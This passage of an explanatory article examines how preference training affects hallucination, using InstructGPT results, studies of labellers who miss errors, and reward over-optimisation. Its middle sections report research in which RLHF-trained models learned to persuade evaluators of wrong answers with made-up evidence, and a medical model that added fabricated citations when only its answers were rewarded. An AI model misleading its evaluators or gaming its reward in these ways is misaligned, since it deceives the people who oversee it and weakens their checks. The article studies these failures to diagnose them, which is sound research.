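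The scoring method adds to the doubt about InstructGPT's gains on TruthfulQA. In the version of their paper published at the NeurIPS conference, Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic metrics overstated the PPO models' gains. They had written in an earlier version that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but changed this to "more often" in the NeurIPS version. Human raters found small but significant improvements over GPT-3 in all but the smallest InstructGPT model, so an improvement is well supported, though not a doubling.

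### More tests of the same models

The paper's appendix has scores for more tasks, and the table gives some of them, as percentages, for the 175-billion-parameter models. The plain TruthfulQA prompt contains six example questions with answers. The cautious prompt adds an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model is completely certain.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text (InstructGPT) |
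|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, plain prompt: truthful | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| TruthfulQA, plain prompt: truthful and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| TruthfulQA, cautious prompt: truthful | 43.8 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 61.0 |
| TruthfulQA, cautious prompt: truthful and informative | 24.2 | 20.6 | 58.8 | 31.5 |
| QuAC, no examples in the prompt | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| Summaries | 19.6 | 22.5 | 22.7 | 22.0 |

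With the plain prompt, InstructGPT did better than the SFT model on both TruthfulQA measures. With the cautious prompt, InstructGPT was truthful less often (61.0% against 85.2%) but gave more answers that were both truthful and informative (31.5% against 20.6%). The SFT model mostly avoided giving an answer, as 64.6% of its responses were truthful but uninformative, compared with 29.5% of InstructGPT's.

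The pretraining text may explain much of that increase. The model trained with PPO alone gave false answers only 5.6% of the time with the cautious prompt. The automatic scorer may have scored this model too favourably, but a general bias towards PPO models wouldn't easily explain a 33-point gap between two of them. Comparing InstructGPT with the SFT model can therefore make preference training look worse than it was.

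On QuAC, the pretraining text had the opposite effect. QuAC contains conversations in which someone asks a series of questions about a passage, so it is the closest of these tests to dialogue with a supplied source. The score measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. PPO alone lowered the score from the SFT model's 45.2 to 34.5, and InstructGPT recovered most of the loss.

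A lower QuAC score doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination. A correct answer written as a full sentence can score lower when the reference answer is only three words long, and preference training may encourage full sentences. Measuring hallucination would require checking whether the passages support the answers.

The summary scores barely changed after SFT. They too measure overlap with a reference, so they are weak evidence of faithfulness. The paper also reports identical scores on news articles and Reddit posts for all 12 models, which suggests that OpenAI copied one row by mistake.

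InstructGPT improved on TruthfulQA but could still accept false premises in questions. Its answer to why it is important to eat socks after meditating was that "some experts believe" this helps the brain return from its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues chose this question to illustrate the fault, so it doesn't show how common the fault is. They suspect the training data had too few questions with false premises.

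### Did preference training make hallucination worse?

InstructGPT had a higher closed-domain hallucination rate than the SFT model (17.2% against 7.8%) but a better TruthfulQA score in OpenAI's announcement. It did better than GPT-3 on both measures, with GPT-3's closed-domain rate at 41.4%. The popular claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the combination of a reward model and PPO, "made hallucination worse" is based on the closed-domain comparison with the SFT model. OpenAI's claim that InstructGPT makes up facts less often is based on the closed-domain comparison with GPT-3. Both comparisons are correct, but neither describes the effect on every task.

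The SFT baseline is the better one for judging preference training, but PPO started from a different SFT model than the one in OpenAI's comparisons. The model in the comparisons went through the example answers 16 times, while PPO's starting model went through them only twice and also trained on some pretraining text. The announcement doesn't give the starting model's hallucination rate. If it was 12%, PPO raised hallucination by about 5 points, but if it was 25%, PPO lowered it by about 8.

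Ouyang and colleagues tried several starting models for PPO, trained with one or two passes through the examples and different amounts of pretraining text. The choice seemed to make little difference to how people rated the final model. But these ratings measured the final model's overall quality, so they don't show how often any of the starting models hallucinated.

Length could also explain some of the gap between 7.8% and 17.2%. Labellers marked each output as a whole, so an output with more claims had more chances to fail. If every claim has the same independent chance of being unsupported, the number of claims needed to produce the higher rate is

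$$\frac{\log(1-0.172)}{\log(1-0.078)}\approx 2.3$$

times the original number. For example, with an error rate of 4% per claim, an output with two claims has a 7.8% chance of containing an error, and one with 4.6 claims has a 17.2% chance. InstructGPT could therefore have been just as accurate per claim as the SFT model if it wrote 2.3 times as much. The announcement doesn't report output lengths, so it can't settle this.

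The samples may also have been small. The announcement gives neither sample sizes nor margins of error, but Ouyang and colleagues combined results across model sizes because they had limited data. With 100 outputs from each model, the margin of error on the 9.4-point difference would be about 9 points, and with 400 it would be about 4.5.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the popular claim: InstructGPT hallucinated more often on closed-domain tasks than the SFT model OpenAI compared it with. It doesn't establish that preference training caused the difference, or that it would increase hallucination on other tasks.

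Labellers still preferred InstructGPT to the largest SFT model 73% of the time. Under the instructions for this evaluation, labellers generally had to put truthfulness above helpfulness, but if the task was not high-stakes, they were to prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful. A model could therefore win most comparisons while adding more unsupported details.

Others have argued that reinforcement learning should reduce hallucination. In a talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described one kind of hallucination as "pattern completion", where a model fails to express its uncertainty, and argued that reinforcement learning can teach it when to do so. InstructGPT's results are compatible with this argument because its reward was for general quality. Later experiments that rewarded "I don't know" showed that reinforcement learning can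 teach caution if the reward favours it.

### Other training runs with mixed results

Results also differ between tests for models other than InstructGPT. In Tülu 3, preference training raised the TruthfulQA score but left accuracy on obscure facts almost unchanged. In *FLAME*, training on general preference pairs raised claim precision on one set of factual requests and lowered it on biographies. These differences arose within question answering, so gains can disappear even when the task stays the same.

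A benchmark can cover many subjects without covering many tasks. HaluEval 2.0, a 2024 benchmark, has questions on biomedicine, finance, science and education as well as open-domain questions. Good results on all of them would be strong evidence that a training method reduces factuality errors across subjects. The method could still make summaries less faithful, because a model that recalls more facts can add them to summaries of documents that don't mention them.

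### Does factuality training carry over?

Factuality training usually targets one kind of answer, so developers need to know whether it also improves others. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, wrong answers fell by 55–56% on TriviaQA, which was in the training data, and by 72–82% on SimpleQA, which was not. Right answers rose by 9 to 12 points on TriviaQA but barely changed on SimpleQA. The models' caution therefore carried over to new questions, but their gains in accuracy did not. SimpleQA is also much harder for these models, which leaves more wrong answers to avoid and fewer chances to gain right ones.

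Some benefits also carried over to longer answers. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on HotpotQA gained slightly more claim precision on biographies than on HotpotQA, though part of that improvement again came from answering more cautiously.

These results don't show whether factuality training on questions makes summaries more faithful. Declining to answer is useful when a model doesn't know a birthplace, but rarely acceptable when it is asked to summarise an article. Researchers could test for transfer by training a model on factual questions and then counting unsupported claims in summaries of similar length, or by training on summaries and then testing on factual questions. Dziri and colleagues found that training on faithful conversations helped on other dialogue datasets, but those datasets, like the training data, gave the model a source to follow.

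Ouyang and colleagues tested how well training on standard benchmarks carries over to customers' requests, though they measured overall quality instead of hallucination. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, both collections of public language tasks. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79%. The FLAN and T0 models also did worse than the SFT model.

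One explanation is that the public datasets didn't reflect what customers asked the model to do. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of their requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A developer who measures factuality only on standard questions could miss changes in most of the tasks people request.

### What developers report about recent models

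Recent figures from developers mostly compare one release with another. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's results for GPT-6.1 Terra and its predecessor on an internal set of prompts designed to induce errors. "Reasoning effort" sets how much work the model does before it answers. The older model's rate at maximum effort is calculated from the reported fall of 18 percentage points.

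| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 53.6% | 16.7% |
| Maximum | about 22.3% | 4.3% |

The newer model made 69% fewer errors at low effort and about 81% fewer at maximum effort. But raising the older model's effort from low to maximum, without retraining, cut its error rate by about 31 percentage points, nearly as much as replacing it with the newer model at low effort. A comparison between releases therefore has to keep the effort setting the same, or it will mix the effect of training with the effect of extra reasoning.

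The benchmark was built to provoke errors, so Terra's error rate in ordinary replies should be lower than the one in six measured here. OpenAI stressed that the result is specific to this benchmark and may differ in everyday conversations, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026).

OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, a default ChatGPT model, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. Both figures are in the *Public evidence library*, a collection of published claims and their sources.

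Both results went in the same direction, but their sizes aren't directly comparable because the prompts differ. A model could also make fewer false claims just because its answers are shorter, so the number of correct claims matters too.

Testing on prompts that an older model failed can also exaggerate a newer model's improvement. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and their errors are independent. If a tester keeps only the 100 questions that the first model got wrong, the second will get about 10 of them wrong. It will seem to have cut errors by 90%, even though it is no better overall. Real models share many errors, so the bias would normally be smaller, but it could affect the results on flagged conversations if users had flagged the older model's replies.

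The gains reported for GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-5.5 Instant can't be credited to preference training alone. Even a perfectly fair comparison between releases wouldn't isolate its effect, because developers can also change every other training stage and the instructions and tools supplied with the model.

Some evidence on release pages is customer praise, which doesn't measure hallucination. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI quotes a researcher at Harvey, a legal software company, who praises the model for pointing out unsupported assumptions. The quote suggests that a customer found the model useful in early testing, but it includes no error rate or comparison with the model before preference training.

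The software around a model can also change its score. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of reasoning tasks with the test organisers' own software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. That test didn't measure hallucination, but search tools or a different way of managing long conversations might similarly reduce errors in factuality tests without any change to the model. OpenAI also revised five of Astra's published metrics after launch, so citations of figures from a release page should include the date of access.

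## Why does the same training help in some tasks and hurt in others?

Preference training discourages only the false claims that a judge notices and marks down. If judges catch most errors in summaries but few in biographies, the same training could make summaries more faithful and biographies less accurate. Good evidence supports this explanation, but it doesn't fit every result. A preference for long answers, the instructions given to labellers and gaps in the model's knowledge could also matter.

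### Errors that judges miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how well people's ratings reflect errors. The study used 900 texts, some from language models and some reference texts, for three tasks: summarising news, describing products and answering how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. The study then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factuality and faithfulness errors had much less effect.

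If a refusal loses more points than a wrong answer, then by the threshold formula for short answers, guessing scores better on average than refusing, however unlikely the model is to be right. That penalty for wrong answers applies only to errors that crowdworkers noticed, and errors they missed may have lost no points.

To find out how many errors the crowdworkers missed, Hosking and colleagues generated another 1,500 texts, some with a hidden instruction to sound cautious or authoritative. They checked 300 of these themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers', excluding refusals.

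| Hidden instruction | Factuality errors found by crowdworkers / researchers | Faithfulness errors found by crowdworkers / researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% / 12.5% | 8.5% / 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% / 20.3% | 5.0% / 15.2% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% / 24.6% | 2.6% / 19.3% |

Crowdworkers reported 57% as many factuality errors as the researchers did in cautious text, 21% in ordinary text and only 9% in authoritative text. Crowdworkers may also have flagged correct claims, so these percentages are not exact detection rates. The researchers checked only about 60 texts in each style, so the differences between the error rates they found in each style could be due to chance. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers in authoritative text is too large to be due to chance.

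The faithfulness column shows that judges can miss errors even when they have the source. The crowdworkers had the article or product specification but still missed most of the errors in authoritative text. They probably didn't spend long looking. They earned £0.60 per pair of texts and a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes a pair, although they had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

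Quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), so training on such ratings could make a model sound more confident. Llama 2 13B Chat, which had PPO-style training on human preferences, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, since the two models differ in many other ways.

In most training runs, people don't judge each new answer, so the errors a reward model misses matter as much as the ones people miss. RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, includes a factuality test in which a reward model scores four answers and should give the accurate one the highest score. Random scoring would succeed 25% of the time. A reward model that does well on this test may still misjudge answers during training, because the test uses a fixed set of answers, while PPO searches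 for answers that the reward model overrates. For instance, the reward model that Kang and colleagues trained on another model's answers overrated false claims on unfamiliar topics.

### Approving wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes errors harder for people to spot. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B to read a passage, choose between two answers to a question about it and argue for its choice. They then trained it with PPO, using a reward model based on either people's verdicts on similar arguments or general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In a separate programming experiment, they rewarded code that passed two simple tests.

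Paid evaluators judged outputs from before and after PPO without knowing which were which. For the reading task, they could consult the passage but had only three minutes. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. For the programming task, they had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | Change in approval of all outputs |
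|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely changed. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but evaluators found the later version's evidence more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. When the researchers rewarded answers for being correct, accuracy rose and evaluators' approval of wrong answers increased far less. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, not PPO itself.

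But the reading experiment had a serious fault. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they could score an argument only on how it sounded. The model in training received only the opening of each passage, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

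Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full text for both models. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but reintroduced the missing-text problems, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study, so the rerun doesn't show how many wrong answers evaluators would now approve.

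The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary preference training, where the reward model normally sees the whole prompt. It is better evidence about what happens when a judge can't check the source, and the original team defended the missing information as realistic for human evaluation. Training made the model more accurate when the source text was available, but only made its arguments more persuasive when the text was missing. The rerun restored the text to both the reward model and the trained model, so it can't show how much of the gain came from a better-informed judge.

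### A model of one extra claim

A simple model shows how missed errors could lead to invention. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that a language model has finished an answer and could add one more claim, which has a probability $p$ of being true. The extra detail earns $d$ points. If the claim is false, the judge notices with probability $q$ and deducts $k$ points. On average, adding the claim gains

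$$d-(1-p)\,qk$$

points, so it pays when

$$p>1-\frac{d}{qk}$$

If $d=1$, $k=5$ and the judge notices 80% of false claims, adding a claim raises the expected score only when the claim has more than a 75% chance of being true. If the judge notices 20%, the threshold is zero, so adding any claim that might be true raises the expected score. Using the crowdworkers' figures for factuality errors as $q$ gives a threshold of 65% for cautious text and about 5% for ordinary text. For authoritative text the threshold is below zero, so adding even a claim that is certainly false raises the expected score.

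This is the same guessing threshold as for short answers, except that the model leaves out a claim instead of abstaining. If judges find errors more easily when they have a source to compare against, we should expect more made-up claims in answers from memory than in summaries.

Several results fit this explanation. When *FLAME* ranked responses without scoring accuracy, $q$ was close to zero, and the trained model made more wrong claims in its biographies. When Roit and colleagues rewarded summaries that a classifier labelled as supported by the source text, $q$ was high for many errors. The summaries became more faithful, but still contained errors that the classifier missed. Sycophancy also fits, because a user who shares a mistake is unlikely to notice it.

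Another of *FLAME*'s results fits the threshold less well. On the AlpacaEval requests, the added claims were more reliable than the original ones, whereas a model that chose its safest claims first would become less precise as it added more. Language models evidently don't add claims in order of reliability, so the threshold is a better description of what the reward favours than of how a model writes.

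The formula also shows why the explanations are hard to tell apart. A preference for detail raises $d$, careless checking lowers $q$, and instructions that treat errors as minor lower $k$. All three move the threshold through the ratio $d/(qk)$, so doubling $d$ has the same effect as halving $q$ or halving $k$. We therefore can't tell from a rise in invented claims which of them caused it.

### Why InstructGPT doesn't fit the prediction

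InstructGPT hallucinated more than the SFT model on closed-domain tasks, where the prompt included the source (17.2% against 7.8%), but did better on TruthfulQA, where there was no source. These results are the opposite of what the simple prediction implies.

The checking explanation can still hold if having a source matters less than reading it. A labeller may already know that breaking a mirror doesn't bring seven years of bad luck, so a false answer on TruthfulQA could be easy to notice. Spotting one unsupported detail in a summary means going back to the document, which the crowdworkers in the 2023 study often failed to do. This is plausible, but it explains the result after the fact. Ouyang and colleagues report how often labellers agreed with each other, but that doesn't show how often they caught errors, because two labellers can miss the same one.

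A reward for length could also explain the closed-domain result. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal, Xu and Durrett found that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of preference training's improvement over SFT. Wen, Zhong and colleagues cite a case from that paper in which a model trained on Stack Exchange upvotes wrote long responses of lower quality. Hosking and colleagues likewise found that raters preferred longer texts until the texts became repetitive.

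InstructGPT may have had a higher closed-domain hallucination rate because it wrote more. Longer answers could also explain *FLAME*'s results on AlpacaEval requests, where answers contained more wrong claims even though their precision improved. Length doesn't explain why precision fell on biographies or why TruthfulQA scores rose.

The gap could instead come from the SFT model. If it gave very short answers, its 7.8% would reflect how little it said. Any model that wrote answers of normal length would then look worse, whatever the preference data favoured, so this explanation differs from a reward for length. Explaining the whole gap would take a 2.3-fold difference in the number of claims, which wouldn't be extreme if one model answered in a phrase and the other in a paragraph.

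OpenAI's instruction to put helpfulness first when ranking the training data could have lowered the penalty for an error. In the illustration with $q=0.8$, reducing this penalty, $k$, from 5 to 2 lowers the threshold from 75% to 37.5%, so the model could add claims that are much more doubtful.

On its own, that should have hurt performance on TruthfulQA too. The two tasks may differ in how much helpfulness depends on truth. A false answer to a question about a broken mirror doesn't help the user, but a summary with one invented date can still be useful. Stiennon and colleagues' results count somewhat against this explanation. Their labellers ranked accuracy below capturing the essence of a post, yet the PPO models' summaries still received higher accuracy ratings than the SFT models' summaries.

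Labellers can also check facts that the model doesn't know, so they can reward a lucky guess, which may encourage more guessing. This explanation fits *FLAME*'s pilot with retrieved facts and Kang and colleagues' experiments on unfamiliar questions. It fits closed-domain tasks less well, because the document supplies the facts.

If labellers rewarded true background information from outside the document, training would favour knowledge about the world over faithfulness to the source. TruthfulQA scores and closed-domain hallucination could then both rise, which is the pattern OpenAI reported. Checking whether InstructGPT's unsupported additions were true would test this idea. Rewarding outside knowledge is risky, though, because most of the details that models trained on XSum added to their summaries were false.

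### When the reward checks only the answer

Two recent studies show that an answer can become more accurate while the support offered for it gets worse. Both trained models with verifiable rewards instead of human raters' preferences, so they are not evidence about preference training itself.

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical questions by searching guidelines, a database of medical facts and research abstracts. The model writes a summary of the evidence with citations, then answers. After SFT, they ran GRPO with a reward for the final answer alone. They used GPT-5.5 to measure the "fabrication rate", the share of claims that have no citation or aren't supported by the text they cite.

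| Training | Accuracy | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| SFT, then reward for the answer only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| SFT, then reward for the answer and its support | 75.1% | 4.7% |

To test whether the models were using the evidence, Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved text with irrelevant material. Accuracy fell by 17 points for the model trained with the full reward, but by only 5 for the model rewarded for answers alone. The second model apparently answered mostly from memory and added citations that looked relevant.

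The full reward contains this rule, along with smaller terms for relevant searches and for using few of them:

$$R=CG+0.5F$$

$C$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. A separate classifier estimates the probability that each claim is supported by its cited text. If every claim scores above 0.7, $G$ is 1 and $F$ is the average score. Otherwise, $G$ is 0 and $F$ is −0.5. A right answer whose claims all pass with an average of 0.9 therefore gets 1.45 points, but one unsupported claim reduces that to −0.25. A wrong answer with the same well-supported claims gets 0.45, which is more than a right answer with one unsupported claim.

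Chen and colleagues also tested the reward with parts removed. Without any reward for support, the fabrication rate was 28.5%. Adding the $0.5F$ term lowered it to 12.8% when unsupported correct answers still received full credit, and withholding that credit lowered it to 4.7%. This is strong evidence that the choice of reward caused most of the difference, because the model and training method stayed the same. The tests cover models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

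The claim-adding model only partly explains this. With no reward for detail and no check on support, $d$ and $q$ are both zero, so extra claims don't affect the score. The model therefore predicts no pressure for or against fabrication, but fabrication nearly doubled. Chen and colleagues argue that answering from memory is an easier way to reach a right answer than using evidence carefully, so training on answers alone strengthens it. Unsupported claims can therefore spread even if judges don't like invented detail, as long as the reward favours a shortcut that produces them.

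GPT-5.5 also scored each model from 0 to 5 on five qualities. After training on answers alone, the score for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82, but the average of all five rose from 3.42 to 3.65, mainly because correctness and consistency improved. A labeller judging overall quality could well have preferred the model with more fabricated support.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem at Meta, where models read a post and a policy, explain their reasoning and decide whether the post breaks the rules. When the models were rewarded for reaching the correct decision, their explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, but mostly because there were fewer statements to check.

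Starting from an SFT model kept the explanations orderly but led to more factual errors in them. The trained model gave plausible reasons for the correct decision even when the policy didn't support them. The team also set the KL penalty to zero, unlike in most of the preference-training experiments, so nothing in the objective kept the model close to its starting point.

Explanations became shorter here, whereas general preference training usually makes answers longer. This fits the idea that $d$ matters, since text tends to get longer when judges reward detail and can become much shorter when only the decision counts. Liu and colleagues then added rewards for reaching a target length and for reasoning that followed the policy. With Qwen3 8B, the length reward alone left the F1 score for finding violations at 0.49, and adding the reasoning reward raised it to 0.61. The margins of error overlap,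 and F1 measures the decisions, not the explanations, so this is only modest evidence that the reasoning became better supported.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could tell the explanations apart by changing one part of preference training at a time, starting from the same SFT checkpoint. They would need to count supported and unsupported claims on both closed-domain tasks and biographies. The table lists a test for each explanation and the result expected if that explanation is correct.

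| Possible cause | What to change | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Judges miss errors | Have labellers check every claim against the evidence before choosing | Fewer errors per claim, even in answers of the same length |
| Judges reward length | Train only on pairs of nearly equal length | Fewer errors per answer, with little change per claim |
| The SFT model's answers are very short | Ask the SFT model for answers as long as the trained model's, without retraining it | The gap between the two models disappears |
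| Instructions put helpfulness first | Have labellers rank the same pairs with truthfulness first | Fewer errors of the kinds that labellers already notice |
| Labellers reward facts the model doesn't know | Remove pairs whose preferred answer contains facts the SFT model can't state reliably | Fewer errors in biographies, with little change in summaries |

Researchers should also measure directly how well labellers notice errors. They could insert known false claims into summaries, biographies and short answers, then count how many the labellers catch under normal working conditions. Without that figure, anyone can make the checking explanation fit almost any result by assuming that labellers were careful on one task and careless on another.

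The causes may also interact. Longer answers take more time to check, so training on pairs of equal length could remove the reward for length and also help labellers catch errors. A study would need some runs that change both causes together, and others that give labellers extra time for longer answers.

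## How do model size and the amount of training change the effect?

On TruthfulQA, preference training has usually helped larger models more than smaller ones. The pattern is less regular on other tests, and on one, only the largest model got worse. Longer training tends to improve answers at first and later make them worse, but most of the evidence for this comes from reward scores, not counts of hallucinations.

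"Scale" can refer to four things: the size of the language model, the size of the reward model, the number of preference pairs, and how far training moves the language model from its starting point. Developers can change each one separately. For example, they can train a very large language model with a small reward model, and ten passes over a few preference pairs may move a model further than one pass over many.

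### InstructGPT at three sizes

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model and 256,000 training responses for each size, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the language model's size. The table shows the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative with the plain prompt.

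| Training | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.7 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| PPO alone | 52.4 | 57.4 | 75.2 |
| PPO with pretraining text | 28.5 | 46.4 | 68.9 |
| Gain from PPO alone | +25.7 | +32.1 | +48.1 |
| Gain from PPO with pretraining text | +1.8 | +21.1 | +41.8 |

The three SFT models scored about the same, so size made little difference before preference training. PPO then helped the largest model most, both with and without added pretraining text. Adding that text cancelled 93% of PPO's gain in the smallest model, 34% in the middle one and 13% in the largest. The released recipe includes the pretraining text, so its results alone understate how much preference training can help small models.

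The paper also tested the cautious prompt with and without example questions. For PPO with pretraining text, the gain over SFT grew with model size on both versions of the prompt. PPO alone showed no such trend, and with the example questions its score fell as model size increased, from 78.9% to 70.4% to 58.8%.

The largest model scored lower because 35.6% of its answers were truthful but uninformative, compared with 1.8% for the smallest. It gave fewer false answers, 5.6% compared with 19.3%. It's also hard to believe that a model with 1.3 billion parameters gave truthful, informative answers to 79% of these questions. The automatic scorer overstated PPO's gains, and it may have done so by different amounts at different sizes. When people rated the answers, the smallest model trained with pretraining text did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

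### Questions that the passage can't answer

SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and some of its questions have no answer in the passage. OpenAI prompted the model to reply "Not in background" to those. The table gives F1 scores for prompts without worked examples, using the same word-overlap measure as for QuAC.

| Training | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.9 | 46.5 | 57.7 |
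| PPO alone | 45.4 | 47.4 | 43.7 |
| PPO with pretraining text | 45.5 | 47.2 | 59.9 |

Compared with SFT, PPO alone raised the score by 8.5 points in the smallest model and 0.9 in the middle one, but lowered it by 14.0 in the largest. This is the reverse of the TruthfulQA result, where the largest model gained most.

F1 is only an indirect sign of hallucination. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "1889" and the model replies "It opened in 1889", those shares are 25% and 100%, so a correct answer scores only 40 out of 100. An invented answer to an unanswerable question scores 0, but so does "Not in background" when the passage contains the answer. If half the questions were unanswerable, a model that always replied "Not in background" would score 50, which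 is more than any of the three models trained with PPO alone.

The 14-point loss could therefore come from more invention, more unnecessary refusals or longer answers. Worked examples in the prompt should have shown the model how short its answers ought to be, yet the largest model still lost 14 points with them (from 65.9 to 52.0). Longer answers are therefore less likely to explain the whole loss, though they still could. Pretraining text removed the loss in both cases, so preference training doesn't have to cause it in a large model.

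### Gains in other model families

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested seven sizes of Anthropic model, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Preference training improved the larger models' scores on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and the improvement grew with model size. On a wider set of language tests, it made small models worse and large ones better, except on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

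Almost all the comparisons in that study came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. Smaller models write differently, so the reward model scored their replies despite being trained on mostly different kinds of text. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured the large models. They also applied reinforcement learning to the pretrained model without the usual SFT stage, so their baseline differs from InstructGPT's.

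*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports scores before and after DPO for four sizes of Olmo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The training recipe was similar for each size. The third column shows how much of the gap to a perfect score DPO closed.

| Parameters | TruthfulQA, SFT → DPO | Share of the gap closed | PopQA, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 42.1 → 46.4 | 7% | 12.7 → 12.3 |
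| 7 billion | 48.6 → 56.0 | 14% | 23.6 → 23.5 |
| 13 billion | 57.1 → 63.9 | 16% | 29.4 → 29.0 |
| 32 billion | 61.3 → 73.5 | 32% | 35.4 → 36.4 |

The largest model gained the most on TruthfulQA, as the largest InstructGPT model did. Preference training changed the score on PopQA's obscure facts by no more than 1 point at any model size. Bigger models recalled far more of these facts, but they had already learned them before DPO.

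Part of the TruthfulQA trend may come from the scoring, which uses the probability of the true answers, as it did for Tülu 3. Suppose a question has one true and one false answer, and training makes the model more confident by squaring the odds. A model that gave the true answer a probability of 75% would then give it 90%, a gain of 15 points. One that gave it 60% would gain only 9 points, and one that gave it 45% would lose 5. Training that only sharpened existing preferences would therefore raise the scores of larger models more, because they already favour true answers more often. Such sharpening doesn't easily explain the gain in the smallest model, which started at 42.1.

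The trend fits the older results, but the training recipe also varied with size. The 32-billion-parameter model trained at a learning rate two and a half times that of the 13-billion-parameter one, so DPO may have changed it more. Its developers had also filtered its training data more heavily. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models each had their own preference dataset, which included responses from early versions of Olmo 2.

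### How far to push the reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model keeps chasing a reward model's score. Asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so they used a stand-in:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, played the part of the human judges.
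2. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses.
3. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels.
4. They trained a language model against a smaller reward model and checked its responses with the gold model.

The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This is over-optimisation: the language model has begun to earn reward for things that the gold model doesn't value. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

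$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

$R$ is the improvement in the gold score over the starting model, and $d$ measures how far the language model has moved from the starting model. The constant $a$ sets how fast the score rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $d=e^{a/b}$.

In these experiments, a larger reward model lowered $b$ and left $a$ almost unchanged. In an invented example with $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7, and all the improvement is gone by about 55. If a larger reward model lowers $b$ to 0.4, the score peaks at 1.79 when the divergence is about 20, so training can go almost three times as far before the score starts to fall.

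The same formula describes DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score, and its typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. For InstructGPT, people gave the best ratings to models with a penalty weight of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor ratings to models with a weight of 0 or 2. Even a weight of 2, 100 times the default, didn't repair the smallest model's losses on SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, both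 tests of reading comprehension.

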